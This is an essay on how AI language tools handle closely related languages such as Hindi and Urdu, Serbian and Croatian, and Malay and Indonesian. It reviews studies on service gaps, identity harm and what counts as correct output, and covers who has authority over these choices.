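Suppose a dictation app mistook Urdu for Hindi, as one of the speech systems in *A Comparative Study of Pre-trained Speech Encoders and Training Objectives* did. A Pakistani's message would appear in Devanagari, a script few Pakistanis can read. To get the Urdu script, they would have to change a setting and dictate the message again. Even someone who reads both scripts might resent seeing their Urdu treated as Hindi. If the mistake happened every day, they might start dictating in English instead.

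The dictation example involves four harms: worse service, extra effort, identity harm and slow pressure on what people write. Identity harm comes from having one's language misnamed, replaced or treated as a lesser form of another, whether or not any understanding is lost. The four don't always occur together. A Croatian who asks for a bread recipe and gets the Serbian *hleb* will understand it, so any harm comes from the offence. A Malaysian may take no offence at an Indonesian reply but still misread a word in it.

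### Worse service

Researchers would have to compare a model's results on the same task in both varieties to show that speakers of one get worse service. The closest study for Hindi and Urdu compares Urdu with English instead.

Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, tested how consistently five models recognise hate speech in Urdu. They used 5,396 posts from six datasets: three in the Urdu script, one in Urdu typed in Latin letters, one mixing Urdu with English, and one English control. Each model labelled a post as hateful, offensive or normal, translated it into English, and then labelled its own translation. A post counted as "missed in Urdu" if the model labelled the original normal but the translation hateful or offensive.

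| Model | Missed in Urdu | Label changed in translation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.9% | 31.6% |

These percentages include harmless posts and cover everything outside the English control, so each model missed a larger share of the posts it classified as harmful in English. The people most affected are the targets of the abuse, who may never have used the model.

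The missed rate depends on the model's judgement of its own translation, and that translation can be harsher than the original. As a check, two other systems translated 125 of the posts for three of the models. With Google Translate, 12% to 15% of labels changed, close to the 10% to 14% with the models' own translations. With the other system, 19% to 25% changed. The quality of the translation therefore accounts for some of the inconsistency.

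The rate also doesn't count abuse that a model misses in both languages, or ordinary Urdu posts that it wrongly flags. A moderation system that deleted those ordinary posts would serve Urdu speakers badly too. GPT-4o changed its label for 18.0% of posts, but only 2.4% were called harmful in English and normal in Urdu. In the other 15.6%, it either switched between "hateful" and "offensive" or called a post harmful in Urdu and normal in English.

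Labels changed least often for the two datasets in Latin letters. Each kind of text came from only one dataset, but the result suggests that script may cause part of the problem. If the researchers had also converted the posts into Devanagari, they could have separated the effect of script from that of vocabulary and compared service in Urdu and Hindi directly.

Poor language labels have already left some speakers of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian without tools. *HPLT 3.0* postponed training one family of models for these languages in Latin script because so many texts were mislabelled. Runić reports that a European index of technological support rates Croatian about twice as high as Serbian and several times as high as Bosnian. The three standards are so similar that grammar can hardly explain the gap. Runić notes that languages whose countries joined the European Union earlier have more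 resources, regardless of how many speakers they have.

Some evidence suggests that models also serve Malay speakers poorly. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that small differences in Malay wording could lead models to misread or refuse a request. In *MyCulture* (2025), models did no better on questions about Malaysian culture when prompted in Malay, possibly because they were trained on too little Malay text. Neither result shows what happens when a Malaysian gets an Indonesian reply. The main danger in that case is probably false friends such as *percuma*, which means "free of charge" in Malay but usually "pointless" in Indonesian.

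### Extra effort

Extra effort is easier to measure. Researchers could count how many instructions, corrections and edits speakers of each variety need to get a usable text.

Nomoto and colleagues point out that Malay speakers can avoid Indonesian replies by adding "Answer in Malay, not Indonesian" to a prompt, but Indonesians never have to add an equivalent instruction. They suggest a language setting, but don't consider it ideal if only Indonesians can rely on automatic detection.

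Adding one sentence is little work, and a user may be able to save it as a standing instruction, but it becomes more of a burden if the model stops following it. The linguist Christian Mair, cited in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026), found that ChatGPT often returned to American norms after a request to keep to British English. This is one linguist's observation rather than a count, but it resembles the drift towards Brazilian usage in the Portuguese tests.

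Users also have to know that they can ask for a reply in their own variety. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote to an open model, OLMo-2-7B, in African American English. When they asked for a reply in the same variety, the model used that variety's distinctive features at 57% of the rate found in authentic text. Without that request, it used them at about 1% of that rate.

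Sometimes the user has to edit the output, as when a Bosnian Serb changes Google Translate's *mleko* ("milk") to *mlijeko*. Runić describes an app called Jatolog that makes this kind of change for more than 4,000 words, but few people adopted it. Others may not have heard of it, or may not have minded the other spelling enough to use it.

### What people call their language

Evidence of identity harm would have to come from people who understand both varieties equally well, so that only the variety or its name could upset them. Most existing evidence is less direct.

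Censuses show that many people name their language on grounds other than how they speak. In Bosnia's 2013 census, about 53% of people gave their mother tongue as Bosnian, 31% as Serbian and 15% as Croatian. These figures are close to the shares of Bosniaks (50%), Serbs (31%) and Croats (15%) in the population, although neighbours from different groups often speak alike. Group and language name match much less closely in India, where 172 million people were Muslim in the 2011 census but only about 51 million people named Urdu. A model that used Urdu with everyone in India who had a Muslim name would therefore usually be wrong.

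A census answer doesn't show how someone would react if a chatbot used another name for their language. Runić reports that many speakers of Bosnian find the name "Bosniak language" insulting, so at least some names cause offence.

Language can also carry political associations. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) cites research in which speakers of Pakistan's indigenous languages treated their mother tongues as markers of identity. In the paper's own tests, models gave more liberal answers in Urdu and more conservative ones in Pashto and Balochi. A model that replies in a different language from the user's might therefore change the political slant of the answer, though this has yet to be shown for Hindi and Urdu.

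In 2023, Runić asked 20 students of Italian at the University of Banja Luka, in Republika Srpska, which language pairs they used in Google Translate, and allowed more than one answer. Eighteen named Italian and Serbian, four named Italian and Croatian, and one named Italian and Bosnian, although Google's Bosnian was the closest to the students' own usage.

The students may have considered Serbian their language and chosen it for its name, despite forms such as *mleko*. Or they may have found that Google translated better into Serbian. Runić considers both explanations plausible. Four others used Croatian, which suggests that identity wasn't the only consideration.

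Twenty people are too few for a precise estimate. Even if Runić had picked them at random from all the students in Banja Luka, the true share using Serbian could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. They all studied one subject at one university, so they may not represent Bosnian Serbs in general, and they can't represent Bosniaks or Croats. Runić also didn't ask them whether the wrong variety upset them.

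### The experiment on varieties of English

For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 informal texts by speakers of standard American English, standard British English and eight less prestigious varieties, including African American, Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English. Native speakers then rated 879 replies to texts in their own variety, scoring nine qualities on five-point scales. Each variety had about 14 raters on average.

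When GPT-3.5 had no instruction to imitate the writer's style, raters found its replies to the eight less prestigious varieties 19% more stereotyping, 25% more demeaning and 15% more condescending than its replies to the two standards. They also rated its understanding of the text 9% worse. These percentages compare average ratings and are not shares of replies. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2026) gives slightly different figures for the same experiment, with replies 16% more stereotyping, 22% more demeaning and 12% more condescending, and understanding 10% worse.

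Replying in the user's variety did not solve the problem. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to imitate the writer's style, ratings for stereotyping rose by 9%. Raters found that GPT-4's imitations showed better understanding but were 18% more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's. One Singaporean described the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply as "slightly cringeworthy". Others were pleased, including a Nigerian who said that ChatGPT responded "like people like me".

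The experiment did not isolate the effect of the variety. The texts were letters, text messages or social media posts, depending on the variety, and each variety had different raters. Some of the gap could come from the subjects of the texts or from stricter raters. To measure the effect of variety alone, the researchers would have needed to show the same people the same reply in two varieties.

British English is the closest parallel in the experiment to Croatian or Malay, because it has its own state, schools and dictionaries. About 45% of the British texts had distinctively British spelling, but only about 5% of the replies did. Even so, average ratings for the British and American replies were within 0.25 points of each other on every quality except demeaning content and formality. American spelling apparently did not make the replies seem much more condescending to British readers.

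That is some evidence that the wrong standard doesn't always offend. But the raters weren't asked about spelling, and people in Britain rarely have to defend English as their own language. A Montenegrin or a Bosniak, whose neighbours sometimes deny that their language exists, might react more strongly to the same kind of substitution.

### Slow pressure on what people write

Researchers could test for slow pressure by following people's writing over several years and comparing those who use a model heavily with those who don't. If the pressure exists, markers of the model's variety should become more common among the heavy users, even in texts they write without help.

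Nomoto and colleagues expect Malaysians who keep getting Indonesian replies to switch to English rather than Indonesian, because many already know English well. Developers would then have less Malay text to train on, the models' Malay would fall further behind, and more people would switch. Nomoto and colleagues predicted this change but did not measure it.

Unedited replies could also affect the training data. Suppose models wrote a fifth of the new pages that Malaysians published, and 66% of those model-written pages were in Indonesian, the same share as ChatGPT's replies in Nomoto's test. About 13% of Malaysia's new pages would then be in Indonesian, and software that sorts pages by web address would count them as Malay.

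The best available figures on whether AI changes how people write are for English. Ugwuanyi counted the phrase "delve into", which many people associate with ChatGPT, in a large collection of online news. It appeared 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words each year from 2018 to 2022, then 4.7 times in 2023 and 4.4 times in 2024. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools. But AI may have written some of the articles, so the count can't show that people write differently when they aren't using it.

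People may also feel pressure in the other direction, to drop words from their own variety so that they don't sound like a machine. In 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote that "delve" was a sign of text written by ChatGPT. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school and that foreign students already faced suspicion of cheating. Ugwuanyi also cites Mair's idea of a "standardisation paradox", in which AI makes English more uniform by favouring standard forms but exposes people to a wider range of Englishes.

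### Four mechanisms, and two standards

Smith and colleagues connect these harms to standard language ideology, the belief that one variety is better or more correct than the others. They describe four mechanisms by which AI systems can reinforce it:

- Legitimation: a model uses one variety by default, so people come to see it as the normal and correct one.
- Stereotyping: a model links a variety to a crude image of its speakers.
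- Appropriation: companies and other outsiders use or profit from a community's way of speaking without its consent.
- Erasure: developers filter a variety out of the training data, or a model refuses to write it.

Smith and colleagues based this taxonomy on sociolinguistic theory and earlier studies, mainly of English, and they present many of the social consequences as plausible rather than proven. Their main examples involve a prestigious standard and varieties with little official support. Serbian and Croatian, Hindi and Urdu, and Malay and Indonesian all have the support of governments, schools and dictionaries, so the mechanisms apply only partly to them.

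Legitimation applies fairly well to Malay and Indonesian. Nomoto and colleagues object that when ChatGPT answers Malay questions in Indonesian, it ranks Indonesian above Malay, although the two standards are equal. But a chatbot would struggle to convince Malaysians that their Malay is incorrect, because their schools and newspapers use it every day. American schools, by contrast, have often treated African American English as a mistake.

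Varieties with a recognised standard may also be treated better in training. Kou and colleagues studied ten series of open models trained on preferences between answers. After adjusting for each reply's length and how likely it already was, they found that this training favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish in all ten series. The models rarely matched any of these varieties in practice, so the difference was hard to see in the replies alone.

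A model might stereotype a variety by exaggerating it. It could use more Persian words in Urdu than any ordinary speaker would, or fill a Croatian text with rare purist terms. Models can also show bias against people because of the variety they write in. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that when models compared dialect writers with writers of Standard German, they showed moderate to large biases against the dialect writers on most traits, though the result for friendliness went against the expected stereotype. A comparison between two standards, such as Serbian and Croatian, might not produce the same result.

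Appropriation is a weaker fit, because a national standard is meant for anyone who learns it. But Smith and colleagues also include impersonation, citing Russian accounts that posed as Black Americans. A model that writes flawless Croatian would help someone in another country pose as a Croatian voter. Croatian users also want flawless Croatian, so developers can't remove the risk by making the model worse at it.

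The standards with the least support are the most likely to be erased. When Runić wrote about Google Translate, for example, it offered Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian but not Montenegrin.

National AI projects won't necessarily remove these problems. Smith and colleagues argue that such projects can make a national standard the dominant variety instead of English, while the country's other varieties remain at a disadvantage. For example, a Malaysian model that never used Indonesian could still reply in standard Malay when someone writes to it in a dialect. When Nomoto and colleagues wrote to ChatGPT in the dialect of Kedah, a state in northern Malaysia, it began its reply in the dialect but switched to standard Malay partway through.

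### Speakers who prefer a standard variety

Some people don't want a chatbot to write the way they do. Smith and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American English preferred chatbots that used mainstream English. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) predicts that speakers of South Tyrol's German dialects will use Standard German with language technology, since most consider their Standard German good enough.

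In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of several varieties of English compared 100 pairs of replies per variety. One reply in each pair had the dialect features of an ordinary user, and the other had a more restrained style meant for an assistant. The raters strongly preferred the restrained style, and some called the ordinary user's style too colloquial or informal. Restrained replies could still have non-American features, and one comment praised such a reply for using the Nigerian spelling of "organise".

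These results are a good reason not to copy every feature of a user's writing, but they are weaker evidence about Serbian and Croatian. South Tyroleans learn Standard German at school and regard it as the formal version of their own language, while Croatians have no such relationship with standard Serbian. For a Croatian, the equivalent of the restrained style would be standard Croatian.

Some people in the former Yugoslavia still write for a joint readership. Runić counts more than 450,000 articles in the Serbo-Croatian edition of Wikipedia, about twice as many as in the Croatian edition and nearly five times as many as in the Bosnian. The Serbian edition is larger, with almost 700,000. Article counts don't measure what readers prefer, but the joint edition shows that some demand for a shared standard remains despite the separate ones. Runić also notes that people in Bosnia can switch between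 variants fairly easily because they encounter all of them.

### Bosnia's divided schools

Keeping varieties apart can cause harm too. In parts of Bosnia, Bosniak and Croat children attend "two schools under one roof", where they share a building but have separate classes and different curricula. In the title of a 2018 report, which Runić cites, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe calls these schools the most visible example of discrimination in Bosnian education.

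Supporters of separate classes appeal to children's right to learn in their own language. If Bosnian and Croatian are separate languages, that right can seem to require separating the children, even though they understand each other. The division also reflects the war of the 1990s and disagreements over how to teach subjects such as history. Runić argues more generally that policies favoring one group's variety lead to discrimination. Linguists can also risk their careers and funding by working with colleagues from another group.

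A model could enforce separation on a smaller scale. Suppose a Bosnian called Ivana asks for help with a letter, and the model infers from her name that she is a Croat and changes *hljeb* ("bread") to *kruh*. She may well use both words, since the Twitter study found more mixing of forms in Bosnia than in any of the other three countries. The model would then be correcting normal Bosnian usage because of a guess about her ethnicity.

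### How to test for identity harm directly

No one appears to have published an experiment on how speakers of Serbian and Croatian, Hindi and Urdu, or Malay and Indonesian react when a model answers them in the other variety. Such an experiment would need to separate the effect of the variety's name from the effect of the words the model uses.

Researchers could test the effect of the name by giving people in Bosnia a reply that is worded the same in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, and labelling it at random as one of the three. Any difference in how people rated the reply would have to come from the label. They could test the effect of the words by removing the label and changing only the words that differ between the varieties, such as *hljeb* and *kruh* for "bread". They could also ask a few questions about the content to check that everyone had understood it. For Hindi and Urdu, they could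 use recordings so that the script doesn't affect the result.

Another group should see a reply with the same number of ordinary spelling mistakes. People dislike errors of any kind, so only a stronger reaction to the other variety than to the misspellings would suggest identity harm rather than irritation at a careless answer.

The experiment would also need far more people than the Banja Luka survey. If 30% of people objected to a reply in their own variety and 50% objected to a reply in the other, researchers would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have to recruit Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs separately, because the same label could please some and offend others.

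## What counts as correct output?

Two people who object to the same reply may have different standards of correctness in mind. A reply could be correct because it follows the dictionaries and grammars of a national standard, because it matches the way the user writes, because it keeps to forms that both varieties share, or simply because the user can understand it. These standards often agree. They come apart on messages like these:

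- A Serb in Bosnia writes *Treba mi recept za kolač bez mlijeka* ("I need a recipe for a cake without milk"). The spelling *mlijeka* is correct in all four BCMS standards.
- Someone in India or Pakistan writes *Kal doctor se milna hai, kya puchna chahiye?* ("I'm seeing the doctor tomorrow, what should I ask?").
- A Malaysian writes *Saya sakit kepala* ("I have a headache"), which is also correct Indonesian.

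Suppose the replies need to include "Mix the flour and two spoonfuls of oil", "Ask about your medicines" and "If it still hurts, contact a doctor".

| Standard | Cake | Doctor | Headache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codified standard | Serbian: *Pomiješajte brašno i dvije kašike ulja*; Croatian: the same with *žlice* | Hindi: अपनी दवाइयों के बारे में पूछिए; Urdu: اپنی دوائیوں کے بارے میں پوچھیے | Malay: *Jika masih sakit, hubungi doktor*; Indonesian: the same with *dokter* |
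| User's own usage | *Pomiješajte* and *dvije*, but no guidance on "spoonfuls" | *Apni dawaiyon ke baare mein puchiye* | No guidance on "doctor" |
| Shared forms | *Dodajte brašno i 30 ml ulja* ("Add flour and 30 ml of oil") | *Apni dawaiyon ke baare mein puchiye* | *Jika masih sakit, pergi ke klinik* ("… go to a clinic") |
| Any form the user understands | Any of these, or *Pomešajte brašno i dve kašike ulja* | Latin letters, or a native script the user can read | Any of these |

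### The codified standard

The main advantage of a codified standard is that anyone can consult it. A teacher and a developer who disagree about a word can open the same dictionary. Codification also puts two national standards on an equal footing, which is why Nomoto insisted that software keep Malay and Indonesian separate. Advocates of standardisation have long argued that a common norm helps people understand each other, deal with officials and get an education. Smith and colleagues report this argument but reply that the benefits have never been evenly distributed.

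But a Serbian dictionary can't establish that the user wants Serbian. Once that is clear, the cake reply is easy, because standard Serbian permits both *ije* and Latin letters. Until then, dictionaries can't settle the choice between *kašike* and *žlice*, or between *doktor* and *dokter*, because both words in each pair are equally well codified.

The doctor message is harder, because neither Hindi nor Urdu has an official spelling in Latin letters. A model that used only codified forms would have to switch to a native script, and so choose between Hindi and Urdu. It would also change the script in most of its Hindi conversations, if they resemble the patients' WhatsApp messages cited in *The Invisible Gap* (2026), where 83% of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites an older figure of 93% for posts by native Hindi speakers, but that figure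 comes from a study of social media content that mixed Hindi with English, which probably raised the share.

Codified norms can also be more purist than the usage of the people who are supposed to follow them. Fałowski (2024), in *Turkish loanwords in the language and minds of young Croatians*, asked 589 Croatians born between 1985 and 2004 how often they used certain words, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"). For a handkerchief or tissue, the Turkish loanword *maramica* averaged 4.78 and the native *rupčić* 1.73. Yet two of the three dictionaries Fałowski consulted refer readers from *maramica* to *rupčić*, and four of the eight language guides also prefer *rupčić*. In Croatia's official gazette, *maramica* accounts for 84% of the uses of the two words, so a model that always wrote *rupčić* would be more purist than the state's own usage.

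This is a good objection to particular dictionary entries, but a weaker one to following the standard in general. *Remnants of Serbo-Croatian Lexis in Present-day Croatian* (Lečić, 2014) reports a smaller survey of 40 young Croatians on 20 sets of synonyms. In 18 sets, the standard Croatian word scored higher than the one a leading dictionary labels Serbian. For "condition", for example, *uvjet* averaged 4.68 and *uslov* 1.10. The exceptions were the words for "shoelace" and "spine". The dictionary's standard word for "spine", *kralješnica*, averaged only 1.78, while the informal *kralježnica* averaged 3.63 and the supposedly Serbian *kičma* 3.40. Both surveys relied on people's reports of their own habits. They also tested words already in dispute, so the gap between norm and usage is probably smaller across the whole vocabulary.

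Usage can also be hard to determine. Fałowski's respondents strongly preferred the Turkish loanword *đon* for the sole of a shoe, but the native *potplat* made up 78% of the uses in one collection of newspaper texts. The respondents may have been thinking of idioms, several of which contain *đon*. A rule that models should follow usage would still have to specify whose usage, and whether spoken or printed.

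Sometimes the codified norm isn't settled either. Šupuković (2025), in *O prednostima i zamkama strojne lekture*, points out that Croatia has no officially agreed spelling manual, grammar or dictionary, so someone has to tell a proofreader, human or machine, whether to write *podaci* or *podatci* ("data"), and *nećemo* or *ne ćemo* ("we will not"). Such choices can look political. According to a study Lečić cites, people who write *ne ću* ("I will not") as two words are labelled right-wing, and those who write *Evropa* instead of *Europa* left-wing. When Šupuković tried ChatGPT, it wrote *podaci* and gave the word's frequency in digital texts as the reason. A model's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence of why it made them, but a system trained to predict text would tend to pick the more common form anyway.

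The Indian government has advised against linguistic purism. Its Ministry of Home Affairs told parliament that official Hindi should be simple, and that officials should not hesitate to write popular words from other languages in Devanagari. Deccan Herald reported that a circular from the ministry's language department suggested replacing *misil* with "file" and *sanganak* with "computer". According to Outlook India's *The Lingua Fracta*, the circular distinguished literary Hindi from the functional Hindi of government offices, and welcomed Urdu words in the latter. So this guidance doesn't support a model filling an ordinary official letter with rare Sanskrit words.

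### The user's own usage

A user's message is good evidence of what that user can comfortably read. Matching its language is also a familiar form of politeness, since people in conversation tend to adjust their speech towards each other's, as Kou and colleagues note. The model can do this without deciding what the language is called.

For the doctor message, this works better than the codified standard. The reply uses Latin letters and everyday words, and it spells the verb in *puchiye* ("ask") the same way the user did in *puchna*. Some evidence suggests that people find such text natural. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), raters found sentences mixing Urdu and English substantially more natural in Latin letters than in the Urdu script. For sentences mixing Hindi and English, they slightly preferred the original script, although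 they described Latin letters as the dominant choice in informal messages.

Matching the user's own usage is difficult because a reply nearly always needs words the user hasn't written. The cake message shows that the user writes *ije* and Latin letters, but not whether they say *kašika* or *žlica* for a spoon. A Croat in Zagreb and a Serb in Banja Luka could both have sent it. To choose a word, the model has to guess where the user lives or which nation they belong to, and spelling is poor evidence of either. *Saya sakit kepala* contains no marker to match.

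Models already copy users' words a lot. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in eight languages. In English, if a user's message contained one of 100 common nouns, the chance that ChatGPT's reply contained it was on average 44 percentage points above its usual level. For users replying to ChatGPT, the increase was 14 points, about the same as between people. ChatGPT also copied more than its users did in the other seven languages.

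This can be consistent with Nomoto's finding that ChatGPT answered most Malay prompts in Indonesian, because a model can repeat a user's words without adopting the user's variety. When ChatGPT took *Jepun* ("Japan") from a Malay question and wrote most of the reply in Indonesian, Blevins' method would have counted the repeated noun as adaptation. Kou and colleagues avoid much of this problem by ignoring phrases that a reply has copied from the request.

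A model can also use too much dialect. Kou and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of replies in which the better one used the user's dialect, either African American English or Singlish. When trained on the most pairs, the model began adding dialect features to its replies to people who had written in Standard English. Its replies to Singlish had from 1.07 to 9.47 times as many of the trained features as the users' own messages, depending on the training run. The problem can be reduced, at least in English. When the researchers added pairs that penalised too much dialect as well as too little, the model still moved towards its users' way of writing, with no detectable increase in dialect for those who wrote Standard English.

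A sensible standard would have the model match the user's script, regional spelling and vocabulary, but not every habit. If a Croatian leaves the accent off *ću* while typing on a phone, the model should still write it. For *DialectLLM*, native speakers of several varieties of English, many of them linguists, judged which grammatical features an AI model should use. Depending on the variety, they rejected up to 90% of the features on an established list. For example, they all accepted that people often use "like" as a filler but said that a model shouldn't.

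### Forms that both varieties share

A reply that uses only forms the languages share is correct for speakers of all of them and can't treat a user as a speaker of the wrong one. A Croatian sentence is still fully Croatian when it has no distinctively Croatian forms. The linguist Katičić, quoted by Lečić, argued that Croatian can't throw out *ruka*, *nos* and *voda* ("hand", "nose" and "water") just because Serbian has them too.

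This standard works as well as matching the user does for the doctor message, because everyday Hindi and Urdu have so much in common. It also works for the headache example, though the result is slightly less precise because a clinic is not quite the same as a doctor. Someone who only needed to phone a doctor may now make a trip.

The cake example shows the drawbacks more clearly. "30 ml" avoids the word for a spoon, but the user now needs a measuring jug. *Dodajte* ("add") replaces *pomiješajte* ("mix") because people in Belgrade write *pomešajte*, so the reply no longer tells the user to mix and drops a spelling the user would have written. A model could reduce these losses by avoiding only the differences that matter to this user, but it would then have to guess who the user is.

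Formal writing often requires words that closely related languages don't share. A report on the economy needs *arthvyavasthā* in Hindi and *ma'īshat* in Urdu. In a chat the model could write "economy", as many Indians and Pakistanis do, but an examiner might not accept it. The same problem arises when a BCMS invoice spells out the number 1000, which is *tisuća* in Croatian and *hiljada* in Serbian.

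Long texts could also sound as if they belonged to nobody. In Lečić's survey, 37 of the 40 Croatians agreed that they could easily communicate in Serbian, but 36 disagreed that Croatian and Serbian were "the same language". Lečić concedes that the wording "one language" might have produced different answers. People with these views might see a text that carefully avoids Croatian words as an attempt to bring back Serbo-Croatian, but this is a guess, since the survey didn't show them such a text. They probably wouldn't notice the avoidance in a reply of one or two sentences, because plenty of ordinary sentences have nothing that marks them as Croatian or Serbian.

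### Any form the user understands

Intelligibility is a practical standard because people who ask for a cake recipe want to bake a cake, and developers might do better to work on getting the quantities right than on the word for "spoon". Intelligibility is also the most tolerant standard, which suits a place like Bosnia, where people often mix forms.

But people may understand less than they think. Lečić also gave the 40 Croatians a list of words that a dictionary labels Serbian, without any context. All of them knew *hljeb* ("bread") and 38 knew *kašika*, but only 21 knew *zvaničan* ("official") and 14 knew *dušek* ("mattress"). Several thought *kajsija* ("apricot") meant "peach". A full sentence would have helped with some of these words, though perhaps not with *kajsija*, since a recipe for apricot cake also makes sense with peaches. Readers who make this mistake don't know they have misunderstood,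 so asking them whether a reply was clear wouldn't reveal the mistake.

If output counts as correct whenever readers can understand it, developers also have no reason to change a default. Many of the 66 Indonesian replies in Nomoto's test would pass, because a Malaysian could follow them. Malaysians would go on reading Indonesian, while Indonesians would never have to read Malay. If Indonesians would be right to complain about a chatbot that answered two-thirds of their questions in Malay, then output must be more than intelligible to count as correct.

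Intelligibility works better as a minimum requirement than as a full test of correctness, because a reply the user understands may still be in the wrong variety. A reply the user can't understand has failed, however well it follows a dictionary.

### Which mistakes are errors on every view?

The four standards also disagree about what counts as a mistake. The table assumes that the user has made clear which variety they want.

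| Mistake | Codified standard | User's own usage | Shared forms | Any form the user understands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variety throughout | Error | Error | Error | Accepted if clear |
| Unintended mixing | Error | Error, unless the user mixes in the same way | Error | Accepted if clear |
| Script the user can't read | Error | Error | Error | Error |
| Serbian in Cyrillic, for a user who writes Latin but reads both | Accepted | Error | Error | Accepted |
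| Rare but permitted form | Accepted | Error if the user would not write it | Error if only one variety has it | Accepted if clear |

A choice of script is an error on every view only if the user can't read it, as when a Pakistani gets a reply in Devanagari. Most Serbs read both Latin and Cyrillic, so replying in Cyrillic to a user who chose Latin ignores that choice, but the text is still correct Serbian.

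If being understood is only a minimum, a reply wholly in the wrong variety should also count as an error, since the other three standards all reject it. But it should count only if the model had some way of knowing which variety to use. Even native speakers can't always tell the two apart. When Nomoto had one speaker of each variety label the 600 test sentences, each got about 50 "wrong", partly because some sentences pass as either. If a Malaysian writes *Saya sakit kepala* and the model answers in Indonesian, it has guessed wrong, but the sentence could be in either variety. If the Malaysian then mentions *ubat* ("medicine", *obat* in Indonesian) and the model continues in Indonesian, that is a clear error.

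Mixing forms from two varieties is harder to judge, because some people do it on purpose or by habit. A Bosnian may well write the Croatian *kuhati* ("to cook") and the Serbian *hemija* ("chemistry") in the same message. The useful test is whether people who write the variety combine forms in the same way. A reply that uses both the Malaysian *Jepun* and the Indonesian *Jepang* for Japan fails this test, since neither Malaysians nor Indonesians normally mix the two.

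A rare but permitted form shouldn't count as an error. *Kralješnica* and *mlijeko* are both correct in the standards they belong to, even though a Croatian may find the first stiff and someone in Belgrade may find the second provincial. Marking them wrong would penalise the model for following the norm. Still, a whole page of such words can read like a parody, and a user who asks for plainer language should get it.

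### How the task changes the answer

The right standard depends partly on what the text is for. Stolac (2010), in *The discrepancy between norms and usage*, argues that actual Croatian usage differs from the handbooks partly because people fail to distinguish the styles that suit different situations.

A legal document should follow the codified standard of the place where people will use it, and its terms should match those in the relevant law. Replacing a legal term with a familiar synonym is risky because a lawyer may ask whether the meaning has changed too. The standard doesn't require purism, though, as the official gazette's preference for *maramica* shows. Šupuković expects machine proofreading to work better on administrative texts, which leave little room for individual style.

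In a school essay, the teacher's handbook matters most, including its choice between *podaci* and *podatci*. Teachers can be strict, and one of Lečić's respondents stopped saying *prijatno* ("enjoy your meal") after a teacher shouted at her for it. If a student asks only for corrections, the model should change what the handbook rules out and leave the rest alone. Matijević (2025), in *Kakav je lektor ChatGPT?*, found ChatGPT-4o weak at this. Of 100 Croatian sentences with mistakes, the free version properly corrected 77 and the paid version 74, and the model sometimes made changes that a user might not want. The test was run in May 2025, so current models may do better.

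In a chat, the user's own usage should carry more weight. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which English an AI system should use in seven situations. They could choose mainstream English, African American English, automatic detection or a setting they controlled, or say they had no preference. Most answers favoured either mainstream English or a user-controlled setting. Respondents preferred mainstream English for email and were more accepting of automatic detection for text messages. This difference between email and texting probably applies to national standards such as Croatian and Malay too, although the preference for mainstream English doesn't. For example, someone who chats in Hindi written in Latin letters may still want Devanagari for a letter to the bank.

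When users ask for a translation, they name the target language, and its codified standard is the natural starting point. The name may not settle every choice. "Serbian" covers both *mleko* and *mlijeko* ("milk"), for example, and a reader in Banja Luka expects the second. The translation should also keep the tone of the original. Under the Indian circular, translations should convey the sense of a text rather than replace it word by word, and a friendly English notice shouldn't become ceremonial Hindi. A translator working between Serbian and Croatian can leave much of the text unchanged, including *ću kupiti* ("I will buy") if the Serbian author already used the infinitive.

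Quoted text should stay as its author wrote it, whatever language variety the surrounding text uses. A Croatian proofreader interviewed by Šupuković doubted that a machine would recognise when an author was quoting misspelled sentences or dialect. Lečić describes recent editions of the Croatian novelist Marija Jurić Zagorka in which human editors changed *Evropa* to *Europa*, and calls such changes completely inappropriate. If a student asks a model to modernise an old passage, it can do so, but it should say that it has changed the wording and leave out the quotation marks.

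## Who has the authority to decide?

Croatian dictionaries give *tisuća* for "thousand" and Serbian ones give *hiljada*, but dictionaries don't settle which word a chatbot should use or whether its settings menu should include Montenegrin. Parliaments, language councils, code-list maintainers, Wikipedia editors and speakers all have some claim to decide these questions. Each controls something, but only the company that builds the chatbot controls what it writes.

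### Laws and courts

Croatia's parliament passed a law on the Croatian language on 26 January 2024, with 95 votes for, 17 against and 10 abstentions, according to *Croatian Parliament Reels In Croatian Language Act* (2024). The final bill, the Government of Croatia's *Konačni prijedlog zakona o hrvatskom jeziku* (2024), requires public bodies to write in standard Croatian and the Latin alphabet, and ministries to employ proofreaders. It does not regulate private communication.

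The bill does apply to private companies through its rules on public notices, including electronic ones. Advertisements must be in Croatian, and companies must use standard Croatian to tell consumers about their goods and services. A company that sells a chatbot in Croatia would therefore have to advertise it in Croatian. But a recipe that the chatbot writes for one person is hardly a public notice, and the bill contains no fines. If a ministry drafts a regulation with a chatbot, the ministry itself has to change any *hiljada* to *tisuća*.

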